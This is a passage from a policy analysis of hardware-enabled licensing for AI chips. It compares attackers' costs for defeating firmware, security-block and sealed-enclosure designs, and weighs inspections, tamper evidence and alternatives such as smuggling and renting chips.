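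| Editing 1,000 security blocks | $20 million | $300,000 | 63% | $1.02 million |

The last column includes the cost of failed attempts. If 20% of enclosures destroy their chips, for example, the attacker must open an average of 1.25 enclosures per working chip, which costs $10,000 in labour and $30,000 in ruined chips. The figure for security blocks is based on one hour of ion-beam editing per block at $300 an hour. Each edit is assumed to have a 99.9% chance of success, so 37% of chips would survive a thousand edits.

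### Results for 100, 10,000 and 100,000 chips

| Attack | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | $10 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Fault injection during secure boot | $5.3 million | $35 million | $305 million |
| Stealing the licence-signing key | $300 million | $300 million | $301 million |
| Opening sealed enclosures | $54 million | $450 million | $4.05 billion |
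| Editing 1,000 security blocks per chip | $122 million | $10.2 billion | $102 billion |

An attacker will choose the cheapest attack that works. For 10,000 chips with firmware enforcement, that is exploiting a firmware flaw, which costs $10 million. For the same number of chips with security blocks, it is the $300 million key theft, because editing the blocks with an ion beam would cost 34 times as much. On these assumptions, security blocks make the attack about 30 times more expensive, which is a large improvement but far less than the cost of ion-beam editing suggests.

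Stealing the key costs $300 million, which is cheaper than editing the chips once the attacker has about 270 of them, and cheaper than defeating sealed enclosures once the attacker has about 6,250. Beyond those numbers, making the hardware harder to attack does not raise what a sensible attacker would pay. For example, doubling the number of security blocks would make editing far more expensive, but the attacker would still steal the key for the same price.

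### Which figures change the ranking

The price of the key matters most and is the least certain. If a bribed official handed it over for $5 million, all three designs would cost about $5 million to defeat, and the years spent developing new circuits would have added almost no protection. If the issuer gave each batch its own key and mixed the batches, an attacker with 10,000 chips might need 100 keys, which would cost $30 billion at $300 million each. Physical attacks would then be cheaper, and security blocks would offer much more protection than enclosures.

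If every security block shared a mistake, an attacker who found it could use it to unlock all the chips. If finding it cost $50 million, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $50 million in total. Designers therefore need to put as much effort into checking the logic as into resisting ion-beam attacks.

Better engineering could make firmware as expensive to defeat as circuitry. Suppose the manufacturer proved its licence-checking firmware free of exploitable flaws and added enough glitch protection that fault injection ruined 20% of the chips instead of 2%. Fault injection on 10,000 chips would then cost about $311 million, slightly more than stealing the key. No manufacturer has publicly shown that its AI chips meet that standard.

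The price of the chip matters less. For 10,000 chips, the ranking changes only if each chip costs less than about $60,000, because opening enclosures then becomes cheaper than stealing the key. Older chips such as the H100, at around $30,000, are below that threshold.

The price of chips affects Petrie's main adversary, a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. At $120,000 each, 10,000 B300s would cost $1.2 billion, so the project would have to steal chips, buy older ones or settle for fewer. If it bought 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, it would have $700 million left, enough for any attack in the table except editing the blocks.

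### Time and equipment

Editing security blocks is also slow. On the same assumptions, each working chip takes about 2,700 hours of ion-beam time, including failed attempts. One machine running continuously would unlock about three chips a year, so unlocking 10,000 within a year would take roughly 3,100 machines. This supports Ansari's view that even states could not realistically edit thousands of chips one by one. A large state could afford $10 billion but would struggle to obtain that many machines and trained operators.

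The time needed per chip matters most when a state plans to break a treaty openly, and for that attacker it is a better measure of security than the total cost. The state can pay the one-off cost in secret, practising on a few chips that it reports as broken, and then expel the inspectors. With a stolen key or a firmware flaw, it could keep 100,000 chips running without interruption. With 100 ion-beam machines, it would unlock only about 320 of them in the first year.

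### Attackers and designs compared

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company trying to defeat enforcement would involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. It might exploit a flaw that it could later claim not to have known about, or tamper with a few chips and report them lost. But larger conspiracies do happen. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees worked on the changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

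A state cheating in secret could employ hundreds of specialists. If it helped design the hardware, it might also plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that one kind of laser can defeat. A state that broke a treaty openly could employ thousands of experts.

The table gives the likely cheapest route for each attacker. It includes deceiving the issuer, which the cost model leaves out because the issuer can end the deception by refusing further licences.

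| Attacker | Firmware | Security blocks | Sealed guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that admits inspectors | Firmware flaw; power records or a whistleblower might expose it | Deceiving the issuer; site visits would probably expose it | Deceiving the issuer; site visits would probably expose it |
| Secret project with 10,000 smuggled chips | Firmware flaw; probably unnoticed unless someone finds the site | Deceiving the issuer, then stealing the key; the issuer might notice the deception but could miss the theft | Deceiving the issuer, then stealing the key; the issuer might notice the deception but could miss the theft |
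| State cheating in secret | Firmware flaw, or a secret order to its own chipmaker; hard to notice | Stolen key or planted weakness; hard to notice | Stolen key or planted weakness; hard to notice |
| State that has expelled inspectors | Firmware flaw; others would expect the breach but the chips would keep running | Stolen key or shared design flaw; others would expect the breach but the chips would keep running | Stolen key, or opened enclosures if the key is out of reach; others would expect the breach but the chips would keep running |

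Hardware enforcement is generally harder to defeat than firmware enforcement for an attacker who has the chips, has no access to the licence-signing key and doesn't fear discovery. If the attacker has that key, hardware offers no advantage, because forged licences work equally well on either design. Hardware does protect against theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, which a thief could use to bypass a firmware check but not a fixed circuit.

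### When firmware may be enough

For some attackers, the expected loss from being caught exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips worth $1.2 billion, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, and the government would confiscate the chips. The expected loss is $600 million, which is 60 times the cost of exploiting the firmware flaw and twice the assumed cost of stealing the key. Firmware enforcement could be enough to deter this company, which can obtain licences legally and has a business to lose.

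Inspectors can create that risk by examining few chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers testing one in every thousand newly made devices. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 of them, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The same arithmetic applies to inspections of chips in use. Four independent rounds at that rate would raise the chance to 98%, provided that inspectors could recognise a compromised chip.

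That condition is a problem for firmware, because an attacker can exploit a firmware flaw without touching the seal that shows whether someone has opened the chip. Inspectors would also have to compare the chip's work and electricity use with its licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are switched on and off, and that tamper-resistant cameras watch the machines. These measures would make it harder to remove a chip for physical tampering, but they wouldn't show which instructions it was running.

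Inspections also deter only owners whose chips inspectors can find. Smuggled chips are the main reason for licensing in export control, and their owners won't register them. A regulator could sensibly rely on firmware enforcement for approved data centres while expecting it only to delay smugglers.

### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Researchers disagree about how secure licensing hardware needs to be, partly because of the word "tamper-proof". O'Gara and colleagues define it by the attacker's budget. A device is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if some can but others can't. By these definitions, an enclosure could be tamper-proof when the only attacker is a company, but only tamper-resistant once a state is also among the attackers.

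Ansari argues that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong goal. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the hardware should cost more than complying with the rules. For states, tampering should leave evidence that others can find through inspections, by cutting open sample chips or by checking a registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

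Ansari also describes the limits of the comparison. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, while AI chips give off no such signal. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't enforce the rules by itself. The nuclear system also took decades to build.

Unlocked AI chips also leave less time to respond than diverted nuclear material does. The IAEA bases its inspection goals partly on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An unlocked chip needs no conversion and can be used at once. Training a model takes time, but a state could begin before the next inspection.

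Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a state has done with its chips. To guarantee what the state will do later, they want chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them, because the state could comply for years and then openly remove the controls. CNAS would start with firmware, then make chips tamper-evident, and then work towards tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections.

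*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more sceptical. It predicts that unless governments and companies make a major effort, controls on the AI chip itself will probably have unfixable flaws. That effort could include replacing millions of insecure chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

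The sceptical paper suggests putting the verification on separate hardware, which engineers could design for security without compromising the AI chip's performance. This would help inspectors learn how a state was using its chips. But hardware that only monitors chips can't stop an unlicensed one from running, so it would replace the verification part of a licensing scheme and leave enforcement to governments.

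Supporters of stronger hardware don't expect it to work without inspections either. Aarne and Petrie say that a scheme could do without a chip registry only under three conditions:

- the devices are perfectly tamper-proof
- they can always block a violation, so nobody needs to threaten punishment
- nobody is worried about chips that lack the controls

They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on such devices. The remaining dispute is therefore whether chips should also disable themselves, and how much money and delay that ability justifies.

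Petrie and Aarne accept that security need not be perfect, as long as breaking the rules isn't worthwhile for most attackers in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that worked without perfect verification. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme while belonging to it. The convention's history suggests that an agreement can fail badly when states can't check each other's sites.

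Ansari's standard seems right for domestic rules, and for treaties whose members want to stay in them. Other governments can respond to evidence of cheating with sanctions or by ending their own restraint. The standard is inadequate for keeping a hostile state's chips switched off after it has left the treaty. Designers working on that problem should specify how many chips the state could unlock in the first weeks and months, since that determines how long other governments would have to respond. They would also have to protect the key to the same standard, or the state could unlock every chip on the first day.

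### Alternatives to breaking the licence

Attackers can get computing power from unlicensed chips, so the price of those chips limits how much anyone would pay to unlock a licensed one. In late November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server. Freedom Bunker's figure is about $3 million, or $375,000 per chip. At that price, someone who could buy a locked chip for $120,000 would save money by unlocking it for anything under $255,000. In the model, every attack on 10,000 chips except editing the blocks costs less than this per chip. Editing the blocks would cost $10.2 billion, enough to buy about 27,000 unlicensed chips if sellers had that many.

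Smugglers can already supply chips that don't need a compute licence, and on a worrying scale. The researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The upper figure is Petrie's threshold for a serious breach.

A customer could also rent the chips. According to Freedom Bunker, an hour on a B300 in the United States costs about $7.19. At that rate, renting 10,000 chips for six months would cost $315 million, compared with $1.2 billion to buy them. The customer wouldn't have to smuggle or unlock anything, but would have to hide the purpose of the work from the data centre, which could cut off access.

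A US rule released on November 16, 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Suppliers need an export licence for these chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, so a company would need at least 14 data centres to rent 10,000 H100s without exceeding it at any one. Those sites would have to operate separately, because the rule counts linked data centres together (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule depends on data centres identifying their customers correctly, so front companies could defeat it much as they could deceive a compute-licence issuer.

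A state could also make its own chips and leave out the licence check. Freedom Bunker reports that large Chinese technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers, including Huawei, while many other Chinese buyers still pay several times the American price for Nvidia's chips. Those prices suggest that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute. As Chinese chips improve, China will have less reason to break licences on foreign ones, and foreign governments will have less control over its computing power.
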